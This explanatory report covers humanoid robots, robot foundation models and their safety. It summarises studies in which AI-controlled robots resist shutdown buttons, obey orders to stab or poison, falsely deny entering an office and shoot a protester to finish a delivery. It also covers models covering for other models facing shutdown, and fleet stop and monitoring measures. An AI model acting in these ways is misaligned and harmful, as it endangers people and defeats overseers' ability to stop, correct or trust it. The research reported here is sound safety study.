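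Human workers far outnumber industrial robots. In 2024 Western Europe had 267 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, or about one for every 37, while North America had 204 per 10,000 and Asia had 131, according to IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026). Humanoids are much rarer. The world has roughly 3.6 billion workers, so there is about one humanoid for every 65,000 of them.

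Investment also doesn't match the number of robots companies make. Figure shipped a few hundred robots at most in 2025, by Omdia's count. Activant Capital, itself an investor, points out that Figure's $39 billion valuation exceeded the roughly $36 billion market value of FANUC, a Japanese company with more than a million industrial robots installed. AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker, had revenue of nearly 2 billion yuan ($300 million) in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). It shipped 9,700 humanoids in that time, so its revenue per humanoid was at most about $31,000.

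### What the robots do, and who steers them

Counterpoint found that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, performance, data production and research. Another 19% went to service and guidance, such as greeting customers. Manufacturing received 13% and warehousing 5%, together about 4,000 robots. At 2025's pace, factories would have installed some 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in the same six months.

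The rival estimate in TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%. The two estimates could be compatible if "commercial" includes robots rented out to dance at shopping centres, but the category is too broad to tell.

Growth in the third quarter came mainly from services. Infox.ru reports that AgiBot may have close to 1,000 robots in the Chimelong amusement parks by the end of the year, and that a project using Galbot's robots in pharmacies has gone from trial to regular operation. Most factory and warehouse projects are still pilots. Counterpoint Research had earlier forecast, in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of installations in 2027. Shipments would have to shift towards those industries very quickly for that to come true.

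Counterpoint's breakdown doesn't show how many of these robots people operate remotely, and the share could be large. "Data production" usually means a person wearing a headset or holding controllers steers the robot through a task while software records the movements. Demonstrations can also mislead, as Tesla's Optimus robots had remote human help when they mingled with guests at a company event in October 2024. When the company 1X began taking orders for its Neo household robot a year later, it offered owners a remote operator for chores the robot couldn't do alone.

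A robot's remote operator provides some of the same check as a worker on the spot, because they can see the room through the robot's cameras and refuse to do something harmful. This check may not last, because recordings of the operator's work help train the model that will replace them.

### From pictures and an instruction to movement

Most industrial robots repeat a path that an engineer programmed, and the program fails if someone moves the part. A robot foundation model works out the movement afresh each time. Given the instruction "put the cup in the sink", it goes through roughly these steps:

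1. Cameras photograph the scene, and sensors in the joints measure the robot's current position.
2. The software cuts each image into small patches and converts every patch into a list of numbers. It does the same to the words of the instruction and to the joint positions.
3. A large neural network combines these lists. Developers have usually trained it first on images and text from the internet, so it already links the word "cup" to the patches that show one.
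4. The network outputs the next piece of movement, for example 2 centimetres forward, a slight turn of the wrist, gripper open.
5. A conventional controller converts this into currents for the motors. In a robot with legs, another fast program keeps it balanced.
6. The robot moves a little, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle starts again.

Step 4 is the difficult one, and designers have tried two main methods. RT-2, a model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, treats movement as a kind of text. It divides the range of each motion into 256 numbered intervals and picks one. If the hand can move up to 5 centimetres either way in one step, each interval is about 0.4 millimetres wide. This method is simple but slow, because the network has to produce the numbers one after another.

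Physical Intelligence's π0, from 2024, uses a method called flow matching to produce a whole burst of movement at once. In training, software takes a recorded movement *A* and mixes it with random noise *ε*:

x = τA + (1 − τ)ε

where τ is a number between 0 and 1. The model sees the mixture *x*, along with the pictures and the instruction, and learns to predict *A* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the real movement. In use, it starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions in ten small steps until it reaches a usable movement. The result is 50 commands, enough for one second at 50 commands per second.

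One model can control many kinds of robot because much of the work is the same for all of them. For example, a robot lifting a cup has to recognise it and keep it upright, however many joints its arm has. Developers put the commands for different robots into a common format, for instance by leaving unused slots empty for a robot with fewer joints. The joint readings help the model identify which robot it is controlling. In the Open X-Embodiment project of 2023, many laboratories pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot. One model trained on the mixture succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods that individual laboratories had developed for their own robots.

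The sharing has limits, because a model usually needs new demonstrations before it works well in an unfamiliar body, and experience with a two-fingered gripper is only partly useful to a five-fingered hand. Unlike separately programmed machines, thousands of robots running the same model share its faults, and one bad update reaches them all. The earlier point about human refusals also applies, since a thousand copies of one model provide far less protection than a thousand independent judgements.

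### How well they work

The hardest test for a robot foundation model is a task or place missing from its training data. Google DeepMind's RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time in tests with objects, backgrounds and settings that were new to the robot, compared with 32% for the previous model. In 2025 Physical Intelligence tested a successor to π0 in unfamiliar homes, where it tidied kitchens and bedrooms but didn't always succeed. Long tasks remained difficult even when models had demonstrations to learn from. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge at the end of 2025, models attempted 50 household tasks in a detailed simulation. The organisers had supplied thousands of human demonstrations of those tasks, but the winner earned 26% of the available credit.

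Those results are old for such a fast-moving field, and current models are probably better. Counterpoint describes a newer design that adds a *world model*, a component that predicts how the scene will change. It says this design can handle new tasks after few or no examples, but gives no success rates. Faisal reports that Sanjay Aggarwal, the F-Prime partner responsible for the firm's robotics report, cautions that enthusiasm for humanoids is ahead of what they can do in production. His caution carries some weight because F-Prime would gain from the opposite message.

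F-Prime reports that in a pilot at a BMW plant, a Figure robot worked for 1,250 hours, loaded over 90,000 parts and contributed to 30,000 vehicles. That is about one part every 50 seconds and three parts per car. The work was useful, but it was a single repeated movement in a place arranged for the robot, and ordinary industrial robots have done such work for decades.

Small failure rates matter a great deal at this pace. If a robot handled each part correctly 99% of the time, at the BMW rate it would make a mistake about every 83 minutes, and somebody would have to fix it. If it were equally reliable at each step of a 50-step household job, it would finish without an error only 61% of the time.

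Hardware also limits what humanoids can do. Human fingers sense pressure and slip across their whole surface, which lets people find a key in a pocket without looking. Most robot hands have far fewer sensors, and their small motors and cables wear out. The basic version of Unitree's G1, one of the best-selling humanoids, has no movable fingers and runs for only about two hours on a charge.

The hourly cost of a humanoid robot depends on how long it runs, as figures in *AI Is Getting a Body* (Beer, 2026) show. Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, works eight-hour shifts at a bearing factory in South Carolina and has moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia. Agility puts its own cost of running the robot at $10 to $12 an hour. In its investor materials, it assumes that a customer pays about $8,500 a month for the robot, compared with $30 an hour for a human worker.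 At that price, a robot working one shift, five days a week, would cost the customer about $49 an hour, and it would have to do about 65 hours of human-speed work a week to match the human wage. Beer, who also writes for an investor, gives Agility's numbers less weight because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and adds that an hourly cost means little unless we know how much work the robot finishes.

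### What the safety standards cover

IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) acknowledges that AI makes robots harder to test and validate, and calls for designs certified to the safety standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The first part of ISO's main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, applies to robot makers, and the second to whoever combines the robot with its tools, fences and sensors into a working installation. ISO published new versions of both parts in 2025.

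Much of the standard deals with three physical quantities, one of which is speed. For example, when a person steers the robot manually from inside its fenced area, it may move no faster than 250 millimetres per second, which gives the person time to step away.

*Separation* is the distance between the robot and the nearest person. If a robot has no fence, sensors can watch for people and stop it before anyone gets within reach. The minimum distance is roughly

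S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r·t_r + b + m

where v_h is the person's walking speed, t_r the time the system takes to react, t_s the time the robot takes to stop, v_r the robot's speed, b its braking distance and m a margin for measurement error and outstretched arms. Take a person walking at 1.6 metres per second and a robot moving at 1 metre per second that reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3, travelling 0.15 metres as it brakes. With a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot must begin to stop when the person is 1.09 metres away.

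When people and robots are meant to touch, the limits on force vary with the part of the body, because a push that an arm can take might injure a face. A 2016 ISO document, now part of the new version of the standard, limits a steady squeeze on the chest to 140 newtons, about the weight of a 14-kilogram load.

Safety controllers that enforce these limits work as interlocks, so the arm will halt at 1.09 metres whatever the AI model outputs.

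But the controllers have no information about what the movement is for. A pharmacy robot can give a customer the wrong medicine slowly, gently and at a safe distance, and a robot in a power plant can turn the wrong valve with acceptable force. The standard assumes that a robot's danger to people lies in hitting, crushing or trapping them. This was reasonable for machines that repeated one programmed path, because an engineer had already decided what the path was for. A foundation model makes that decision while the robot is running, and measurements of distance or force cannot check it.

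The standard also fits humanoids badly. It covers industrial settings, whereas most humanoids are in parks, shops, schools and laboratories. It also relies on stopping the robot, which is normally the safest thing to do with an industrial arm. But a robot on two legs has to keep its motors running to stay upright, so cutting the power may make a heavy machine fall on someone nearby.

ISO has been preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance. It was still a working draft in 2025, when humanoid shipments were already in the thousands. It too covers physical safety, such as falls and safe ways to stop, so even the finished standard would not address the problem of robots taking wrong actions.

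### What investment shows about risk

Investment measures what investors expect, which can differ from how much the robots are used. State of AI's reviewers doubted that humanoids would soon do useful work, so they predicted that funding would dry up. Funding doubled instead, but the reviewers still think their doubt may prove right.

A writer for the trade association A3 believes that robotics is in a bubble and compares it with the early years of self-driving cars, when investors put large sums into many companies and very few survived. The comparison is fair, but self-driving technology went on to work even though most of the companies that investors backed in 2021 failed. F-Prime describes Waymo as the only Western company with meaningful deployments of driverless vehicles, and those vehicles carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

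How much machinery adds to the risk of losing control of AI depends on how many actuators an AI system can reach, what they can do, and how long they would keep working without people. Humanoids have added little so far because there are few of them, most do undemanding jobs, and people have to charge, repair and rescue them. Military robots deserve at least as much attention, because they attract similar sums of money and could replace soldiers, whose ability to refuse orders is a safeguard.

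Robot foundation models could increase the number of capable robots faster than shipment figures would show. A humanoid takes months to build and deliver, but if a model became reliable enough, companies could install it on some of the 5 million industrial robots they already own, although many would first need cameras and new controllers. Investors in Skild AI and Physical Intelligence are betting on something like this. Their money makes it more likely that capable AI will control general-purpose robots, but it isn't evidence of how the AI would behave, which researchers have to test directly.

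## What happened when language models were given robots to control

Researchers have tested language models by connecting them to robot dogs, mechanical arms and drones. Most recent tests used general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, which learned mainly from text, images and code rather than from recordings of robot movement. Some tests measure skill, while others check whether a model avoids hurting people or lets them switch it off. These safety tests bear more directly on loss of control.

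### Robot dogs and beach balls

In August 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave eight employees, none of them robotics experts, a day to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. It split them at random into two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the teams first drove the dogs with the manufacturer's controller, then had to steer them through software they wrote themselves, and finally tried to make them find and fetch the balls with nobody steering.

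The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks, and the other team finished six. On the tasks that both finished, Claude's team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot dog and reading the robot's sensors. The team without Claude believed wrong advice online and discarded the easiest connection method. It still had no connection at lunch, so the organisers gave it a hint. Later it wrote its control program faster than Claude's team, which produced about nine times as much code over the day and got distracted by side projects. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

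The only dangerous moment that day came from a human mistake. Claude's team told its robot dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, when the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the dog and switched it off.

The experiment was very small, with eight participants. Anthropic's staff also use Claude every day, so losing it probably slowed them more than it would slow most programmers.

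In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), also at Anthropic, tested Claude without the human teams. Claude Opus 4.1, the 2025 model, got stuck connecting to the robot when it worked alone. Claude Opus 4.7, on its own, took 9 minutes 35 seconds to do the four tasks that both teams had finished. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes and the team without it 361 minutes. A researcher still plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands.

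Opus 4.7 couldn't fetch the ball either. It moved the dog behind the ball and knocked it towards the start, but couldn't control the ball well enough to get it there. These models are suited to software jobs like connecting to a sensor, but nudging a rolling ball requires watching where it goes and correcting the next push. Ilie and colleagues add that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve the model's robotics skills, so the gains came from general progress.

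### The software between the model and the motors

How well a model controls a robot depends heavily on how people connect the two. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several models at different levels of control. In the most demanding kitchen tests, a model had to choose every movement of a simulated arm to do tasks such as putting a plate on the stove, and success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%. No model got a collapsed humanoid robot back on its feet.

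The models were also far too slow to balance a legged robot, which takes about 83 commands a second. A language model needed several seconds to produce one command, so the experimenters had to pause the simulation between commands.

Language models did much better when other software handled balance and joint movement. A model could tell a robot dog to go forward or turn while a separate controller moved its legs. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100 across eleven navigation tasks. Language models could also supervise a robot foundation model that moved a robot arm. This pairing generally did worse than the foundation model alone, although the strongest language models helped with tasks it couldn't do by itself.

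A language model's poor score at driving motors directly is little reassurance. Berman and colleagues point out that leg controllers are widely available for most commercial robot dogs, so an AI system that gained access to one of these robots would rarely have to work out how to walk.

Models flying drones have shown a similar mixture of skill and failure. In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, models had to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, divided the job into five parts and used AI coding tools to build a reference program for each. Claude Fable 5 did best of the 15 models. Its best runs matched or beat the reference program on four parts, but its average run did so on only three. On a real drone, it followed a person more closely than the reference program did, but it also flew into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

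Such scores go out of date quickly, and July's kitchen failures no longer show the limit of what general-purpose models can do. By December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had beaten the leading specialised robot models at handling objects, in experiments cited in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026).

### Dangerous orders and dangerous initiative

In September 2026 Robocurve, an independent evaluator, published a test called RoboHarm, in which models controlled a real pair of robot arms and received openly dangerous orders, such as stabbing a baby doll, pushing a screwdriver into a toaster and mixing household chemicals that give off toxic gas. Three models received each of five orders twenty times. According to Downing's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (2026), the testers used no jailbreaks (tricks for getting round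 a model's safety training). The results below come from *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

| Model | Refused | Attempted | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2% | 97% | about 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20% | 80% | 34% |
| MolmoAct2, a robot foundation model | 0% | – | 6% |

*AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. That model, Fable 5.1, must therefore have refused one of the five orders every time and attempted the other four every time. MolmoAct2 never refused, so its only safeguard was its clumsiness, which better training would remove.

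A model that recognised the doll as a doll might reasonably have seen no harm in the order, but that reasoning doesn't excuse obeying an order involving toxic gas. People gave all of these orders, so RoboHarm mostly measures how easily someone could misuse a robot. Doing whatever a user asks is dangerous in this test, but it would be desirable if the user asked the model to shut down.

Barez (2026) reports in *AI robots can go rogue* that he and his colleagues used ordinary text to get robots controlled by language models to perform hazardous acts.

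Safety training for chatbots seems to transfer poorly to robots, partly because the danger of a movement depends on its surroundings. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), the engineer George Pappas gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine when the water goes into a mug but harmful when it lands on someone's hand. A robot therefore can't refuse all pouring the way a chatbot can refuse all requests for a bomb recipe.

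Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested how five Claude models handled six everyday situations, first described in writing and then acted out with a simulated robot that the models controlled. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version but did much worse with the robot, often because they misunderstood what was around them. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. In 62 of 100 runs of another situation, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, despite knowing or suspecting that it had. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to bring out failures, so these rates don't predict how often the models would fail in a home.

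The knife incident was probably an accident caused by poor perception. The false denial matters more for loss of control, because people who rely partly on a robot's own reports to supervise it need those reports to be true.

Models can also cause harm that nobody requested. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated delivery robot whose tools included a gun. Their only job was to deliver a package. In one scene, a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, and GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and carried on with the delivery. In another, a man was beating a worker, and Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

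Few delivery companies will arm their robots, and a model may well behave differently when it suspects that the people are simulated. Even so, shooting a protester to finish a delivery is closer to the behaviour that worries researchers than obeying a bad order, because the model itself chose violence to achieve an ordinary goal. Three of the models never did this, so it isn't inevitable when a language model controls a robot.

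*LEASH* (Huang, 2026) describes RoboRisk, the broadest of these tests, which has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on physical robots. Some tasks test whether a model refuses a dangerous job, while others test whether it notices a hazard partway through or resists instructions planted in its surroundings. Six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, generally had high harm rates. Adding a separate AI model to review each task, each action and each irreversible operation reduced the harm for all six, with little effect on speed or the amount of work completed.

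### The robot dog and the shutdown button

In February 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested whether a language model would let someone switch off the robot it controlled. Its paper *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes how the model patrolled a room with a robot dog, seeing through the dog's camera and sending it movement commands. A big red button in the room was labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", and pressing it would shut the robot down on its next action.

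When the model saw a person press the button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and in 52 of 100 in simulation. In simulation, an explicit instruction to allow shutdown made this less frequent, but it still happened. Palisade's summary doesn't name the model, which matters because other experiments have found large differences between models.

The physical and simulated results could easily reflect the same underlying rate. A model that resisted 52% of the time would resist three times or fewer in about one of every seven sets of ten trials. Ten trials are enough to show that the behaviour can happen on a real robot, but too few to estimate how often it does.

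The button also worked through software. A switch wired to the battery would have stopped the dog whatever the model did, so Barez recommends a physical emergency brake that doesn't depend on the AI.

### A survival drive or a confusing instruction?

The test followed a dispute over an earlier Palisade experiment without a robot. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut its machine down. Several models interfered with the shutdown. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind investigated why.

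Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a similar task and counted anything other than immediately accepting the shutdown as non-compliance, even trying to save its work first.

| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown might come, and it should comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
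| The same, plus a warning that a newer model would replace it | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. The model also complied every time the shutdown came after it had finished the maths. With the clearer instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, published a small replication by one of its participants. In it, o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none with DeepMind's.

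Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the model was trying to do what it had been told and couldn't tell which instruction took priority. In its written reasoning, the model often suggested that the shutdown warning might be part of the puzzle. They see this as evidence of accident risk, where unclear instructions lead to a harmful result that nobody intended, rather than of a model pursuing its own agenda. They don't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and they accept that models may have a mild preference for staying on.

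Their explanation fits the robot dog quite well, since a dog that shuts down can't finish its patrol. But Palisade's instruction to allow shutdown didn't end the resistance in simulation. It would be useful to repeat those trials with DeepMind's clearer wording, which specifies what the model should do with its unfinished job.

Some readers thought the DeepMind analysis missed the point because their concern was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that certain steps, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal. An AI system with a task could resist shutdown, even without any fear of death, if it can work out that being off would stop it from finishing. One critic argued that an instruction can forbid resisting shutdown, but people can't list in advance every other harmful step that a capable system might find useful. A defender replied that much of the problem becomes manageable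 if a plain sentence can reliably make a system put a limit ahead of its goal.

The critics seem right that an unfinished task is enough to make a model resist. DeepMind's results still matter, because a model that obeys a clear instruction is much easier to manage than one that doesn't. It is unclear whether models will keep obeying such instructions as companies train them to pursue longer and harder tasks.

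### What the larger study adds

Palisade's researchers later published a much larger, peer-reviewed version of the maths experiment, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), with more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models. As the title indicates, they attribute the resistance to incomplete tasks, so they don't need a survival drive to explain it either. They disagree with DeepMind mostly about how reliably instructions prevent it.

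*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction to allow it. When the user's message included a request to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the message clarified that it should shut down even if this interrupted its work. Its rate fell to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

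Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the *system prompt*, a message that the model receives before anything from the user. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Developers normally put standing rules in the system prompt, so a robot maker would probably put a rule about the off switch there.

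The philosopher Thorstad doubts that much can be inferred about catastrophe from the study. It used only one kind of task, maths, which involved no significant harm. The stubborn resistance came largely from one of the thirteen models, and DeepMind had removed such behaviour in other models with clearer instructions. These are good reasons not to treat the percentages as forecasts, but they are less reassuring for someone buying a robot, who doesn't choose the wording of its system prompt and may not know which model it runs.

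Even a perfect score in 1,000 runs is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, giving 50,000 humanoids one shutdown order each would produce about 150 failures.

Models have also resisted the shutdown of other AI systems, which an interrupted task does not explain. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes research in which two models did this. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons to mark another system's wrong answers as correct, reasoning that this would raise that system's score above the shutdown threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do work that would get another model shut down, which is easier for people to deal with than deception. Robots that covered for one another would be harder to supervise than any single robot.

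### One model in many bodies

When thousands of robots run copies of one model, their failures are no longer independent. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 10,000 robots and each has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious failure on any day. If the failures are independent, about one robot fails each day, which a repair team can handle, and more than five fail on the same day only once every four or five years. Now suppose instead that all the robots share a fault, and that each day there is a one in 10,000 chance of an event that triggers it in all of them. The average is still one failure a day, but the company would go 27 years on average without seeing a failure, and then all 10,000 robots would fail on the same day.

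Real fleets would fall somewhere between robots failing independently and all failing at once. Robots in different buildings encounter different objects, so a fault triggered by an unusual object would appear in one place at a time. Simultaneous failure needs a common trigger, such as a software update, a date or a message that reaches every robot.

The experiments suggest that copies of one model would mostly act alike, though not always. In RoboHarm, Fable 5.1 refused each order either every time or never, so a thousand copies would probably nearly all have responded to an order the same way. GPT-5.6 was less consistent, but it shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs, so most of a fleet running it would have done the same in that situation.

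Sharing a model also lets engineers correct a fault once and send the fix to every robot, though this only works if the robots accept the update.

### Switching off a fleet

Project Fetch's runaway robot dog was easy to stop because somebody stood close enough to grab it. A fleet would be much harder to stop. If the same 10,000 robots were spread over 2,000 shops, hospitals and homes, twenty technicians, each visiting six sites a day, would need about 17 working days to reach them all.

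People on site could do most of it sooner. A shop's staff can press the emergency stop or unplug the charger, and many current humanoids run for only a few hours on a battery. But the staff would have to get the message, believe it and be able to reach the robot safely. This approach would also work less well with robots that change their own batteries.

A permanent network link would let the maker stop every robot in seconds, but it could also let anyone who gains access control them. Import AI (2025), a newsletter about AI research, reported that Unitree, which made the robot dogs used in Project Fetch, had installed a remote connection on some of its dogs without telling customers. Researchers found that anyone with the right key could control every dog on that network and see through their cameras. The newsletter commented that a misaligned AI would use this kind of technology.

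Engineers can reduce this danger with a link that carries only a stop signal, connected to a circuit that the robot's AI can't change. An intruder could then halt the fleet but not steer it. Engineers could also make the robots stop unless they regularly receive permission to keep running. The robots would then stop even if somebody cut the link, but any network failure would also stop the whole fleet, and stopping some machines suddenly is dangerous.

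Models such as Claude and GPT-6 run on large servers in data centres, so their developers can cut off every robot that uses them by refusing its requests. A robot foundation model often has to run on the robot itself, because a distant server would respond too slowly to control fast movements. Replacing chatbots with models that run on the robots would therefore make a fleet more capable and harder to stop from a distance.

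### From small demonstrations to loss of control

None of these experiments produced a loss of control. Many of the robots existed only in simulation, and the people running the physical tests could cut the power at any time. The researchers had also given the models access to the robots, so the experiments did not test whether an AI system could obtain that access against people's wishes.

One robot dog that resists its off switch disproves the claim that models never do this on real hardware. But such a small demonstration can't show how often it would happen in ordinary use, especially since the experimenters built a situation in which shutdown conflicted with the task. The artificial setting could bias the results in either direction. Gemini probably resisted more because it suspected the warning was a puzzle, but a model that suspects its behaviour is being tested may act more carefully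 than it would in a warehouse.

The evidence about skill is firmer, because a model can't connect to a robot's sensors by accident. In less than a year, working alone on the same robot dog, Claude went from failing at the first step to beating both human teams by a wide margin. A forecast that depends on language models staying bad at controlling robots is therefore unreliable.

It is much less certain whether a more capable model would use a robot to resist people. The shutdown results varied greatly with the model and the wording, which suggests that developers have considerable influence over this behaviour today. But the most troubling results came from ordinary jobs such as patrols and deliveries, and companies will give robots many such jobs.

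## Laboratories that AI systems can run

A language model can run an experiment even if it can't steer a ball across a floor, because most laboratory machines stay in one place and do one job each. A liquid handler puts measured amounts of liquid into trays, an incubator keeps the trays warm, and a plate reader measures how brightly their contents glow. In a *cloud laboratory*, customers operate machines like these remotely by writing and sending instructions in software, which suits a language model far better than balancing a two-legged robot does.

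Customers of a cloud laboratory never have to visit the site, so an AI system that placed orders would look much like any other customer unless somebody checked.

### How GPT-5 ran a protein experiment

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a cloud laboratory in Boston, had GPT-5 look for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. In this method, technicians break bacteria open, keep the liquid inside, called lysate, and add DNA, sugars, salts and other ingredients. Molecular machinery in the lysate then builds the protein that the DNA encodes. The recipe is hard to improve because it has many ingredients that affect one another.

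According to Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the experiment ran in a loop:

1. GPT-5 designed a plate, which is a plastic tray with 384 tiny wells. Each plate held 78 recipes with four copies of each, and the remaining wells held reference samples and controls.
2. A software schema, meaning a set of rules for what a valid design looks like, checked the layout, the number of copies, the stock of each ingredient and the permitted amounts. Some designs failed, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as it needed.
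3. Other software turned each design into instructions for the machines, using procedures that Ginkgo's staff had written.
4. Robots filled the wells, left the plate at 30°C for about 20 hours and measured its glow. The test protein is fluorescent, so a brighter well contains more of it.
5. The results went back to GPT-5 as a data file. It wrote notes on what it had learned and designed the next plates.

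The team went through six rounds in six months, changing several things along the way.

| Round | Plates | Recipes | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no example data. Staff adjusted the stock solutions to make dispensing more accurate |
| Second | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 had the first round's results |
| Third | 64 | 3,586 | Staff added ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
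| Fourth | 48 | 3,211 | GPT-5 got internet access, data-analysis tools, fuller measurements and a paper describing the best published recipe. Staff improved the DNA and the lysate |
| Fifth | 62 | 4,244 | Little |
| Sixth | 128 | 7,809 | The team selected designs by grading GPT-5's reasoning against criteria written by experts |

The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published one, and produced 27% more of it per litre. Cost fell and yield rose sharply in the fourth round, when GPT-5 got its new tools and the staff improved the ingredients. Because these changes happened at the same time, the results can't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-5.

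The robots searched for the recipe, but the figure of $422 comes from a test that people carried out by hand in small tubes. In the robots' plates, the same recipe made only about a tenth as much protein per litre, probably because less oxygen reached it.

Published counts of the experiment's size also differ. Smith and colleagues report a total of 480 plates and 29,527 recipes, although their counts for the six rounds add up to only 28,008 recipes. OpenAI's announcement of 5 February, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), gives 580 plates and more than 36,000 recipes, as does the paper's discussion section. Neither document explains the difference. The total of 480 seems to cover only plates whose results went back to GPT-5. The other 100 plates would have held about 65 new recipes each, close to the average of 62 for the 480, so they were probably ordinary test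 plates that the team ran but left out of the six rounds.

### What people still did

Smith and colleagues describe the human work as mostly preparing, loading and unloading materials, but their list of who did what includes more tasks. Eight people made batches of lysate, others prepared the stock solutions and the reference protein, and an outside company made the DNA in bulk. Eight people prepared and loaded materials or did experiments by hand, and six helped monitor the laboratory remotely.

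GPT-5 also depended on people to buy ingredients. It suggested so many new ones that the team asked it to rank them. The staff bought those they could find, but most of the enzymes it suggested weren't for sale.

Some of the most useful human work was troubleshooting. According to GPT-5's notes on the first-round data, results from supposedly identical wells varied by more than 40%. To fix this, Ginkgo's staff had to test the stock solutions by hand. They diluted some so that the machine could dispense them accurately, and changed others that were forming solid particles. The typical variation fell to 17%. OpenAI acknowledges that practical details like these still need experienced operators.

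Smith and colleagues also chose not to let GPT-5 write instructions for the machines. The model could vary the recipe only within a range that the laboratory had prepared for. This is an example of *pre-authorised limits*, which people set in advance so that a machine can act within them without further approval. In the fourth and fifth rounds, the team didn't score the designs and picked at random from those that had passed the software check.

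Two faulty designs got through. Each well had room for 20 microlitres, less than half a drop. Buffer, DNA and lysate took up 9 microlitres, leaving 11 for the ingredients that GPT-5 could vary. In one design, GPT-5 changed the supposedly fixed amount of buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the total came to more than 20 microlitres. The team then added a rule against this. In the other, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, and every well contained only two kinds of sugar.

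Two bad plates out of 480 is a good record, and neither did any harm. But the first shows that such checks catch only the errors their writers anticipated. The schema tested whether the laboratory could carry out a design, but not whether the result might be dangerous. The shelf gave better protection, because GPT-5 could use only what people had put there. Even this limit loosened during the experiment, as people added ingredients that the model had suggested.

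Every author works or used to work for OpenAI or Ginkgo, and the two companies paid for the research. The team optimised the recipe for a single protein. When they tried one of their best recipes on twelve other proteins, it made detectable amounts of nine.

### Systems that see the bench or write the machine code

GPT-5 designed its plates without information on where the robot arm was or how much liquid remained in a bottle. VERID, part of the work presented in Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* (October 2026), gives an AI agent this information. It keeps a *digital twin*, a continuously updated software copy of the workbench that records the arm's position, the liquid in every well and the number of unused pipette tips. Before a command reaches the robot, VERID checks that the arm won't hit anything or suck up air instead of liquid. 张 (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*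 that the system also saves video and a log of every action so that researchers can work out later what went wrong.

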